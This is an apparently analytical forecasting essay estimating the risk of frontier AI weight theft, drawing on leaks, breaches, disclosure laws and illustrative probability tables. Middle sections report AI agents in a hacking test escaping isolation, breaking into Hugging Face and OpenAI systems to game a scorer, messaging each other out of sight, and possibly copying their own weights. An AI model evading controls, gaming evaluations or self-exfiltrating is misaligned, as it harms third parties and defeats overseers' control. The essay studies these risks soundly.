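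The French company Mistral had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It gave an early model to a few customers, and in late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed copy to Hugging Face. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an over-enthusiastic employee of one of those customers had leaked it. He said it was an old model built on Meta's Llama 2 and that the copy carried a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies it).

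The risk from sharing grows with the number of people who hold a copy, just as insider risk grows with staff. If each holder independently has a 0.5% chance of posting it within a year, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 holders and over 99% with 1,000. We can't estimate the true rate per person from the two leaks, because nobody has counted the models that developers shared this way without a leak. One such model is Meta's OPT-175B, which had not leaked by the end of 2022.

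The Mistral leak helps with the insider calculation because someone took the weights and then published them. The court cases gave almost no evidence of how often a person who takes something takes the weights. The leaker worked for a customer, so the number of people with privileged access should include anyone at a partner or customer who holds a full copy. That adds few people or none for a developer that keeps every copy on servers it controls.

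### Outsiders using a secret model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities, The Next Web reported. Only a limited number of companies were meant to test it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

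According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also drew on information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking, and still had access when Fortune wrote about it on 23 April.

The group could send Mythos requests and read its answers, as a paying customer could. This access defeats the purpose of a restricted release and would let someone collect answers for distillation, but it doesn't include the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. The trading program that bet on Manifold against a theft announcement wrote that Anthropic had "explicitly stated weights were not stolen", but the statement in The Next Web doesn't mention weights.

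Press descriptions of the case can also mislead. Fortune wrote that the model had "leaked". Another automated comment on the same Manifold question uses "the Anthropic Mythos leak" for a different event, in which a blog post was left in an unsecured data store. A forecaster counting headlines could easily record two leaks of Mythos, though no weights are known to have got out in either event.

### Break-ins at OpenAI

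The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The newspaper did not report how the hacker got in. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public because no customer information had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

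A smaller breach in May 2026 affected two OpenAI employees' devices after attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used open-source software library, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). The attackers took a limited amount of login material from code repositories. OpenAI said it found no evidence that anyone had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, which would include its weights.

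The 2023 hacker could have learned things useful to a weight thief, such as which systems matter and who runs them. So could whoever holds the stolen logins, if OpenAI did not cancel them in time. RAND scores this kind of partial progress as success.

### What the Hugging Face reports establish about weights

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

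According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents copied four private code repositories, login credentials and some private test data from Hugging Face. The report doesn't list any model weights. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, but the private models that customers keep there would be more relevant to theft.

On 19 July the agents also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the cluster as supporting its virtual machines, the simulated computers in which agents carry out their tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cluster held any weights, or whether the secrets could have given access to weights stored elsewhere.

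OpenAI discusses weights only in describing its clean-up. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models that drove the attack and locked down their weights. It found and shut down one more saved version on 29 July. It moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. OpenAI (2026) had already announced, in a 28 July update to its first public statement, that the main model was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. In the August post, OpenAI also says it is tightening access to weights more generally.

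A company might take all these steps just to stop anyone from running a dangerous model again, so they don't show whether a copy got out. The version found on 29 July suggests that OpenAI did not at first have a complete list of where the weights were, and RAND lists poorly guarded copies as one way attackers could steal weights.

OpenAI's assurance covers customer data and the working of its products. Unlike its statement about the May breach, it doesn't mention intellectual property. The omission may be only a difference in drafting, but a forecaster can't read the assurance as a denial that intellectual property was taken.

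METR's investigation can't fill the gap because it focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR also did not set out to check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The agents could have had time to copy a large model's weights over a fast enough connection. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In the nearly three hours between the last two events, a connection of one gigabit per second could carry about 1.3 terabytes, not much less than the full weights of Kimi K3. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the agents tried this, or that they had a fast enough connection. The largest single file whose size it gives is 731 megabytes, and the agents brought that file into OpenAI's systems.

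### How long the news took

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public knew | Did weights get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024, from The New York Times | No, on the published account |
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Within days | As soon as the link spread | Yes, publicly |
| Mistral's early model | Late January 2024 | Within days | As soon as the upload was noticed | Yes, publicly |
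| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | By 21 April | 21 April, from Bloomberg | No evidence of it |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 (first internet access in May) | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Not stated |

The two public leaks came to light almost immediately. In the other three cases, someone other than the developer told the public first. OpenAI did not disclose the forum breach for over a year. In 2026 it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but the victim had already published an account.

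"Developer knew" also describes the July 2026 breach only loosely. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached the site until a week afterwards. But in late May, eight weeks before anyone connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach, one team at the company noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and decided that it need not stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

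That matters for any estimate that assumes quick detection. Forecasters polled at FAR.Labs gave a bit under a 50% chance that the US government would learn of a theft by a state within a month. OpenAI took just over a week to connect an attack by hundreds of agents to its own systems, even with help from the victim's disclosure, and that attack was much noisier than a careful thief's would be.

### A model that copies itself

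Weights could also leave without a human thief if a model copied itself to machines outside its developer's control. A commentary on the July incident, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that this did not happen. The commentary doesn't consider it especially likely, but objects that people are treating the incident as over without that evidence. The request is fair, and independent investigators with access to the logs for 19 July could probably answer much of the question.

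A reader of the commentary objected that a large model needs so much specialised memory that the owner of the machines would notice it running. That is a strong point about running a copy, since Kimi K3 needs about sixteen high-end chips, but storing a copy is much easier. From 9 to 13 July the agents stored files for the attack in an account on another company's service, and they put some of the private data they took into public Hugging Face repositories. Weights handled the same way could leak publicly by accident, even if the model that moved them never ran again.

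Self-copying is a form of exfiltration, but most published estimates leave it out or are unclear about it.

| Estimate | Would any of the five incidents count, on present evidence? | Would self-copying count? |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.Labs poll: a state steals a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | No | No, it needs a state |
| Dean's percentages for an AI escaping its data centre | No | Yes, it is all they cover |
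| RAND's scores for 38 attack routes | As partial progress: the forum breach probably would | No, the attacker classes describe people |
| Metaculus: any frontier lab's weights stolen or leaked before 2030 | Leaks like LLaMA's would; the others would not | Unclear |
| Metaculus: training compute of any exfiltrated AI | LLaMA and Mistral's model might, but fall far below its thresholds | Probably, but it has no forecasts |
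| Metaculus: the July 2026 agents took OpenAI weights | Only if somebody confirms it | Yes |
| Manifold: one of four labs announces a theft by cyberattack | No | Doubtful, since the lab would have to call its own model's actions a cyberattack and a theft |
| Manifold: theft publicly attributed to a Russian actor | No | No |

Anyone estimating the chance that weights leave by any route should therefore include a separate estimate for self-copying. Dean's 30% for December 2027 is the chance that an escape would succeed, so the estimator has to multiply it by the chance that a model tries. If a model had a 5% chance of trying in a given year, the risk from self-copying that year would be 1.5%. If the risk from human thieves were 10% and the two risks were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.985, or about 11.4%.

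The July incident is better evidence of how likely an escape is to succeed than of how likely agents are to attempt one. The agents wanted to pass a test, and METR's account of their motives doesn't include any wish to preserve or copy themselves. But they might copy weights if that seemed useful for another task. Other developers have a similar problem. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their agents and that Meta and Google had seen similar behaviour.

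### Allegations of theft

No public report up to December 2026 identifies a case of anyone taking the core weights of a closed frontier model, though some of the coverage could give a different impression.

Alper's article reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in AI. According to the French text, a machine translation, few cases of stolen weights are known, but it gives no example. The companies had not responded when the article appeared. If they answer and Khanna publishes the results, the data could improve these estimates more than another poll would.

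Other accusations concern copying a model's behaviour. In a warning covered by eSecurity Planet in September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". Its five headline findings include no allegation of weight theft, although the report also has a classified annex. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* carries a headline about the White House accusing China of stealing from Anthropic. The headline doesn't specify what China allegedly stole, so a forecaster should find out before counting it as weight theft.

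The Financial Times report that Daily Sabah relayed in December is also easy to misread as evidence of theft. It cited security assessments that Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those assessments concern how well the companies could withstand an attack, and they could be accurate even if no attack has succeeded.

### What the record implies for each estimate

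How much the record of breaches and leaks matters depends on what each estimate counts. It directly tests estimates of publicly known thefts. The Manifold question about four labs stood at 41% in May 2026, and nothing reported as of December would resolve it yes. Unless one of the four companies announces a theft before the year ends, the program's 18% estimate will have been closer than the market's. One result can't show that 41% was unreasonable, but it would add to the evidence against it.

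The Metaculus question on any frontier lab is different because it may well resolve yes if a large company shares an old or minor model with selected users and one of them posts it. A good deal of its 57% to 68% probability may therefore come from the chance of leaks like those of LLaMA and Mistral's model, though nobody can tell how much. It would be a mistake to use that figure as the chance that someone steals the newest weights of a company that never shares them.

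None of these cases provides evidence of theft by Russia. In the only case where the developer formed a view of the hacker's origins, OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual.

The absence of a confirmed theft does not contradict RAND's high scores, because they measure attackers' useful progress against an ordinary company. The forum breach and the TanStack attack are examples of such progress against a leading developer. Neither RAND nor these incidents can show how often such progress gives attackers the weights.

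Dean put the chance that OpenBrain's best model could escape at under 1% through December 2026. OpenAI's agents took over research machines in July 2026, which makes that estimate look harder to defend. But the incident doesn't show that his estimate was wrong for the event he described, because the machines that run an agent's tools may not hold its weights.

Only the 2026 incidents are new since the FAR.Labs poll. The forum breach and both public leaks were known by November 2024, and the participants had presumably taken them into account. To see how much the July 2026 incident should add, suppose an estimator gives a 40% chance that a state mounts a serious operation against a company this year. She thinks the company's defences are equally likely to be strong, in which case the operation has a 20% chance of success, or weak, in which case it has a 50% chance. Her risk for the year is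 14%. If an incident like July's is twice as likely at a company with weak defences, weak defences become twice as likely as strong ones, and the risk rises to 16%. These inputs are invented, but most reasonable choices give a change of a few points. OpenAI has also tightened its research systems since July, so she might reverse part of the increase when she estimates the risk for 2027.

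## Allowing for thefts that are never detected or disclosed

A theft of weights enters the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody then tells the public. Forecasting questions resolve on that record, so their probabilities are for publicly known thefts. Getting from there to the probability of theft means allowing for both steps:

P(publicly known theft) = P(theft) × P(detected, given theft) × P(disclosed, given detected)

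### Working backwards from a market price

If a theft has a 47% chance of being detected and a detected theft has a 50% chance of being disclosed, the public would hear of 23.5% of thefts. Both inputs are illustrative. The 47% comes from the January 2025 poll that Dean published, and the 50% is a placeholder, because nobody has measured how often AI companies disclose thefts.

The trading program on Manifold put the chance of an announced theft at one of four labs at 18%. Dividing by 0.235 gives a 77% chance of theft. The market price was 41%, and dividing that by 0.235 gives an impossible 174%, so either the market price was too high, thefts come to light more often than the two illustrative figures allow, or both. Even if a theft were certain, a 41% chance of an announcement would require detection and disclosure to be about 64% likely each.

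| Detected | Disclosed, if detected | Share of thefts that become known | Theft probability implied by 18% | Theft probability implied by 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | Impossible (144%) | Impossible (328%) |
| 47% | 50% | 23.5% | 77% | Impossible (174%) |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 45% | Impossible (103%) |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 28% | 64% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 21% | 48% |

The same 18% forecast fits a theft probability of 21% or 77%, so anyone who starts from a market price needs to justify the assumed chances of detection and disclosure as carefully as the price. The estimate also depends on the question's wording. The Manifold question counts any cyberattack since the market opened, about two and a half years before the May 2026 price, so a theft in 2024 that a company announced in late 2026 would resolve it yes. The 77% therefore covers possible thefts by hackers over roughly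 three years, and it probably excludes thefts by insiders.

The 47% also isn't quite the probability needed here. The poll asked whether the US government would learn of a state's theft in under a month, but the chain of estimates should use the chance that anyone able to report a theft learns of it before the deadline, which might be years away. Allowing more time raises the figure. Counting only what the developer itself can detect might lower it, since a government may learn of a theft by spying on the thief.

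### How long intruders stay unnoticed

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is a yearly report on the break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time, meaning the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The North Korean cases are probably the closest match to a planted employee at an AI developer.

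A stay of 122 days is long enough to copy all of Kimi K3 at about 13 gigabytes a day.

These medians cover only detected intrusions. If a third of espionage intrusions are never detected, investigators find a third of all of them within 122 days, and the median for the whole group is longer by an unknown amount.

The espionage figure is also hard to reconcile with the poll. Half of the espionage cases that came to light took 122 days or more, so at most half came to light within a month. If weight thefts followed the same pattern, 47% could surface within a month only if at least 94% surfaced eventually, which few security specialists would claim. The poll's participants may have expected weight theft to be easier to notice than ordinary spying because the files are so big, or they may have had great confidence in American intelligence. Dwell time is also counted from the break-in, and a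 spy may not reach the weights until months later, which would shorten the gap between theft and discovery. Still, the comparison suggests 47% is on the high side for one month.

A victim can find an intruder and still not know what it took. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM, a family of espionage tools that gives attackers hidden, continued access, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Attackers install it on equipment such as virtual private network appliances, which ordinary security software doesn't monitor and which keeps little data for investigators to examine. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days. A developer that did so and discovered the intruder on day 400 would have no logs from the first ten months, so it might never establish whether the weights had been copied. The middle term of the chain therefore covers two events, noticing the intruder and working out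 that it copied the weights. In the Ding case, Google could establish the copying only because it still had the logs.

In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, outsiders alerted the victim. Some of them were presumably criminals demanding money, which a state that wanted to keep its copy of the weights secret would not do.

### From the developer's knowledge to the public's

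The public learned of the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum about fifteen months after the company's executives did. A forecasting question about that breach with a one-year deadline would therefore have resolved no.

The trading program on Manifold wrote that companies have "every incentive to downplay or not disclose breaches". Disclosing a weight theft would alarm customers and investors and invite regulation. OpenAI stayed silent about a hack in 2023 partly because the hacker seemed to have no ties to a foreign government. That reason would not apply to a theft by a state, so a company in that position would be more likely to call the authorities. The authorities might then want to keep the theft secret themselves, to avoid showing the thief how they found out.

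Some evidence suggests that AI companies do disclose breaches. OpenAI announced the small TanStack breach in 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents, though in those cases an outside victim could have gone public first. A 50% chance of disclosure within a few years is a tolerable guess, but 20% and 80% are both easy to defend.

### What the law requires developers to report

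Three sets of rules now mention stolen weights by name, two of them in American states.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, is the broadest. Developers of the most capable models can sign it voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed that those duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. The Code lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example, and defines it as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself.

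The duty applies when a model's involvement "led to" a breach, a slightly clumsy phrase that fits a model used for hacking better than a stolen one. But the definition explicitly covers human thieves, so a company that relied on the phrase to stay silent would have a weak case.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is much narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, has the same condition. PYMNTS had described a RAISE Act that required developers to report any theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, but that appears to be the version the legislature repealed and replaced when it brought the law closer to California's. Enforcement of the amended act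 starts in January 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which weight thefts a developer must report | Any, including reasonable suspicions | Those that cause death or bodily injury | Those that cause death or bodily injury |
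| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What others may learn | The Code requires no publication, and EU confidentiality rules apply | Reports are exempt from public-records law; an anonymised yearly summary goes to the legislature and governor from 2027 | Reports are exempt from disclosure; an anonymised yearly summary goes to state leaders from 2028 |

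Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies Anthropic's newest weights and keeps them, and the company finds out a month later. If Anthropic follows the EU Code, it has five days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a report of the theft, because nobody has died. None of the three requires anyone to tell the public.

A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems may count as a reportable incident in both states even if nobody is injured. Their definitions include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These laws could therefore cover an escape by a model more easily than a theft by a nation-state.

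Compliance is also hard to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the California law includes no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, though Morrison Foerster points out that the RAISE Act does not. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about how they carry out their published safety frameworks, with an exception for statements made in good faith. An estimator can therefore give a little more weight to a company's explicit denial that its weights were stolen than to its silence.

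The EU Code should make it more likely that some official knows of a theft. It does much less to help a forecasting question resolve correctly, although more people could then disclose the theft. Members of Congress don't appear to have a routine source of this information either. Representative Khanna had to write to the companies for their data on attempted thefts, as Alper reported.

### What a record without a confirmed theft proves

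Apart from the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, the public record contains no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. Even if this record covered 20 developer-years, for example five companies over four years, it would be only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for events that have never happened. Let r be the number of thefts per developer-year, s the share of thefts that become known, and n the number of developer-years. The expected number of known thefts is r × s × n, and if thefts are independent and the rate is steady, the chance of seeing none at all is

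e^(−r × s × n)

where e is about 2.718. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would be a one-in-twenty fluke. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, the bound is the rate that makes r × s × n equal to 3, or

r = 3 / (s × n)

If every theft becomes known, the bound is 3/20, or 15% a year for each developer. If only a quarter do, the 20 years give as much information as five fully observed years, and the bound rises to 3/5, or 60%.

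| Share of thefts that become known | Upper bound, thefts per developer per year | The same as a chance of at least one theft a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 26% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 45% |
| 10% | 1.50 | 78% |

The last column is lower than the middle one because a developer can lose its weights more than once in a year.

Even the first row is compatible with a lot of theft. At 0.15 thefts per developer a year, there is a 53% chance that at least one of five developers loses its weights in a given year. At 0.6, the five would suffer three thefts a year on average, or twelve over the whole period, and there would still be a 5% chance that the public had heard of none.

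Delayed disclosure weakens the record further. If every theft became known, but only after fifteen months, as with OpenAI's forum, any thefts from the last fifteen months would still be unknown. Excluding that period for five companies removes 6.25 developer-years and raises the bound from 15% to 22%. The remaining years are also the oldest, when the models were worth less to a thief.

An upper bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, so it should not be quoted as an estimate. An estimator might start out thinking that theft rates of 2% and 15% are equally likely. If every theft becomes known, the chance of an empty record is 67% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so an empty record reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If only a quarter become known, the chances are 90% and 47%, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to 34%. An empty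 record is therefore good evidence for the lower rate if the estimator trusts detection and disclosure, but only mild evidence otherwise.

### Whether stolen weights would show themselves in use

A sceptic could argue that most thefts come to light, because a thief would run the stolen model and its developer could then recognise it, for instance with the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests. Even if the developer didn't, a rival that suddenly matched the best American models would attract attention. On this view, s is close to 1 and the empty record can be taken nearly at face value.

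The argument is weak when the thief keeps the model private. The secret phrase works only if the developer can send the stolen model a message, and an intelligence service running it in its own building would not accept outside messages. Because Anthropic runs Claude itself, it could discover that customers had used the model in ways that might support biological weapons, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. It is harder to see what people do with a model on their own hardware. The sixteen or so chips needed to run Kimi K3 also would not stand out in a government data centre.

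A sudden jump in a rival's abilities would be more visible, but hard to interpret. The extraction of capabilities that the House Homeland Security Committee described could cause one without any theft of weights. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude is about what distillation would produce. The absence of a jump is also weak evidence that no theft occurred. CBS News reports that Moonshot itself says Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That is some evidence that Moonshot doesn't have those companies' newest weights, or at least doesn't use them in the models it publishes. It is hardly any evidence against theft by a spy agency that saw no reason to share the weights with a company whose products people around the world examine.

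The sceptic is right that a public leak would probably be noticed. Once anyone can download the files, the developer can compare them with its own number by number, without needing a secret phrase. The leaks of LLaMA and an early Mistral model both became known within days. An old, obscure model posted under another name could escape notice for a while, but a 95% chance of discovery seems fair for a recent model from a leading developer.

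So the chain should be calculated separately for the two kinds of theft. Suppose 90% of thefts are private, with a 15% chance of becoming known, and 10% are public leaks, with a 95% chance. Overall, 23% of thefts become known, close to the 23.5% from the first calculation. But leaks make up 41% of known thefts and only 10% of all thefts, so anyone who learns about weight theft from the news will overestimate how often thieves publish the weights. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.16 leaks per developer per year. For private thefts the limit is one per developer per year, which is too high to be of much use.

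## Combining the evidence into an estimate by actor, developer and year

No published estimate gives separate probabilities for theft by an intelligence agency, a disgruntled engineer or an escaping model. Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a project list for people entering the field, includes "mapping out threat actors, kill chains, and their likelihoods" as work that still needs doing (a kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack). An estimator can do a rough version in a spreadsheet by defining the event, then splitting it by thief and by what happens to the weights. For each thief, the estimator assigns a probability to a serious attempt and another to that attempt succeeding. The estimator then combines these figures across companies and years, and only afterwards compares the result with other people's estimates.

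### Fixing the event and splitting it

In this example, a theft means that someone copies, without authorisation, the complete weights of a model that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI keeps secret. The model must have been the company's most capable at some point in the twelve months before the theft. The theft must happen between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, and it counts whether or not anyone discovers it. A leak like LLaMA's doesn't count, because Meta had already given those files to outsiders.

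Each theft counts under the type of actor that directed the copying, so that the total includes it only once. A theft by an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service counts as state theft, and a theft by a gang that later sells the weights to a government counts as criminal.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage done by hackers who use AI, but its structure also suits weight theft. For each of nine kinds of attack, it estimates the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the resulting harm. Weight theft doesn't need the harm figure at this stage. The first two figures can be replaced by the chance that an actor of a given type makes at least one serious attempt on a given company's weights in a year. The chance of success then has to cover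 everything the actor tries during that year, including repeat attempts.

All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Actor | Serious attempt in a year | Success if tried | Yearly risk to one developer | Share of thefts that become public leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top state | 15% | 20% | 3.0% | 2% |
| Other state | 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Criminal group | 25% | 2% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Insider acting alone | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 30% |
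| The model itself | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Any of them | | | 5.0% | 9% |

The yearly risks add up to 5.1%, and combining them properly, as 1 − 0.97 × 0.992 × 0.995 × 0.994 × 0.998, gives 5.0%.

The 15% for top states implies a 56% chance that at least one of the five companies faces such an operation in a given year. That may be too low. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen was describing a threat to China and did not mention acquiring the models, but an intelligence service that worries about a rival's tool has a reason to want a copy. The 20% for success seems to be at the low end of the defensible range for a company at SL3. According to a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's risk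 report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic said that no frontier developer can yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or against states that chain together unpublished software flaws.

Criminals have less to gain from stealing weights. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. A sale to another government might bring over $100 million, though he also doubts this if free models are only months behind. Criminals can also use a powerful model without stealing it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which attackers run their work on someone else's model and leave the owner to pay. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected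 AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for such models or trying stolen access keys.

The 2% estimate for insiders corresponds to a company where 1,000 people have privileged access, one in 1,000 of them takes something confidential each year, and one in 50 of those targets the weights.

The row for theft by the model itself is the most speculative. rud.is reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July, and in ten runs the AI took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access, and none of the actions described involved copying weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes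 three more incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. These cases show that models will break into systems in pursuit of a task, which is some reason to put the chance of an attempt above zero. The 5% estimate for success is close to the 4% that Dean gave for August 2027.

### Five developers and three years

If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 23%. Three years contain fifteen developer-years, so the chance over the whole period is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. The same calculation for public leaks alone, at about 0.47% per developer per year, gives about 7%.

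The weakest assumption here is that thefts at the five companies are independent. If each company's risk stays at 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year could be anywhere from 5%, if all five always lose their weights in the same year, to 25%, if no two ever do. Assuming independence gives 23%, which is near the top of that range, so most kinds of dependence will lower the estimate.

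Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a flaw in shared software lets a thief take weights from all five companies at once. To keep each company's total annual risk at 5%, its risk from other causes must fall to about 3.1%. The chance of at least one theft is then 16% in a year and 41% over three years. The expected number of companies robbed each year is still 0.25, but thefts are more likely to happen together. For someone worried about one thief getting all five models, this is worse than the independent case, even though the chance of at least one theft is lower.

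One attacker trying all five companies has a similar effect. If there is a 25% chance that a state mounts a campaign in a given year, and the campaign has a 20% chance of succeeding against each company, every company still has a 5% risk. The chance of at least one theft is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8^5), or 17%, in one year and 42% over three years.

That example can also give a different result if the estimator assumed that the state picks one company and gives up if it fails. The same 25% and 20% would then give only a 5% chance of theft for the whole industry. Allowing the attacker to move on to the other four companies raises it to 17%. So an estimate for one company should specify whether it includes attackers who failed elsewhere first.

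### Low, middle and high cases

In this table, each pair gives the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top state | 5%, 10% | 15%, 20% | 50%, 40% |
| Other state | 3%, 4% | 10%, 8% | 25%, 15% |
| Criminal group | 10%, 1% | 25%, 2% | 50%, 5% |
| Insider acting alone | 1%, 20% | 2%, 30% | 4%, 50% |
| The model itself | 1%, 2% | 4%, 5% | 10%, 15% |
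| One developer, one year | 0.9% | 5.0% | 28% |
| Five developers, one year | 5% | 23% | 80% |
| Five developers, three years | 13% | 54% | 99% |

The range from 13% to 99% exaggerates the uncertainty, because the low case needs every input to be low at once. Changing one input at a time is more informative. Raising the chance that a top state tries from 5% to 50% raises the three-year estimate from 37% to 85%. Raising that state's chance of success from 10% to 40% raises the estimate from 42% to 71%. Varying the chance that other states try moves it between 50% and 62%. No other input shifts it by more than about eight points.

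The estimate therefore depends most on how often top states try to steal weights, which is also the input with the least public evidence. Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when nine security experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed far more about the numbers of actors and attempts than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100% while a count has no ceiling. Still, gathering evidence about attempts is probably more useful than spending the same time refining the chance that a model escapes.

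Murray and colleagues handled uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each expert gives a range for every input. A computer then draws one value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In the resulting spread of answers, all-low and all-high combinations are as rare as they should be. A weighted average of the low, middle and high cases is a crude substitute. With weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, it gives 55% over three years. The result depends on when the averaging is done, because averaging the three yearly rates first gives 9.6% for each developer, and putting that into the formula gives 78%.

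### What should change the yearly figure

**Hacking tools.** Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues, based on misuse Anthropic detected on its own models, that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Symantec's decoy captured the instructions of an AI hacking agent with about 74 functions. They told it to scan for targets, break in and install software for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The researchers found none of its techniques new, but thought that combining them lowers the skill an attacker needs. If AI raised a criminal group's chance of success from 2% to 8%, the yearly risk to one developer would rise from 5.0% to 6.5%.

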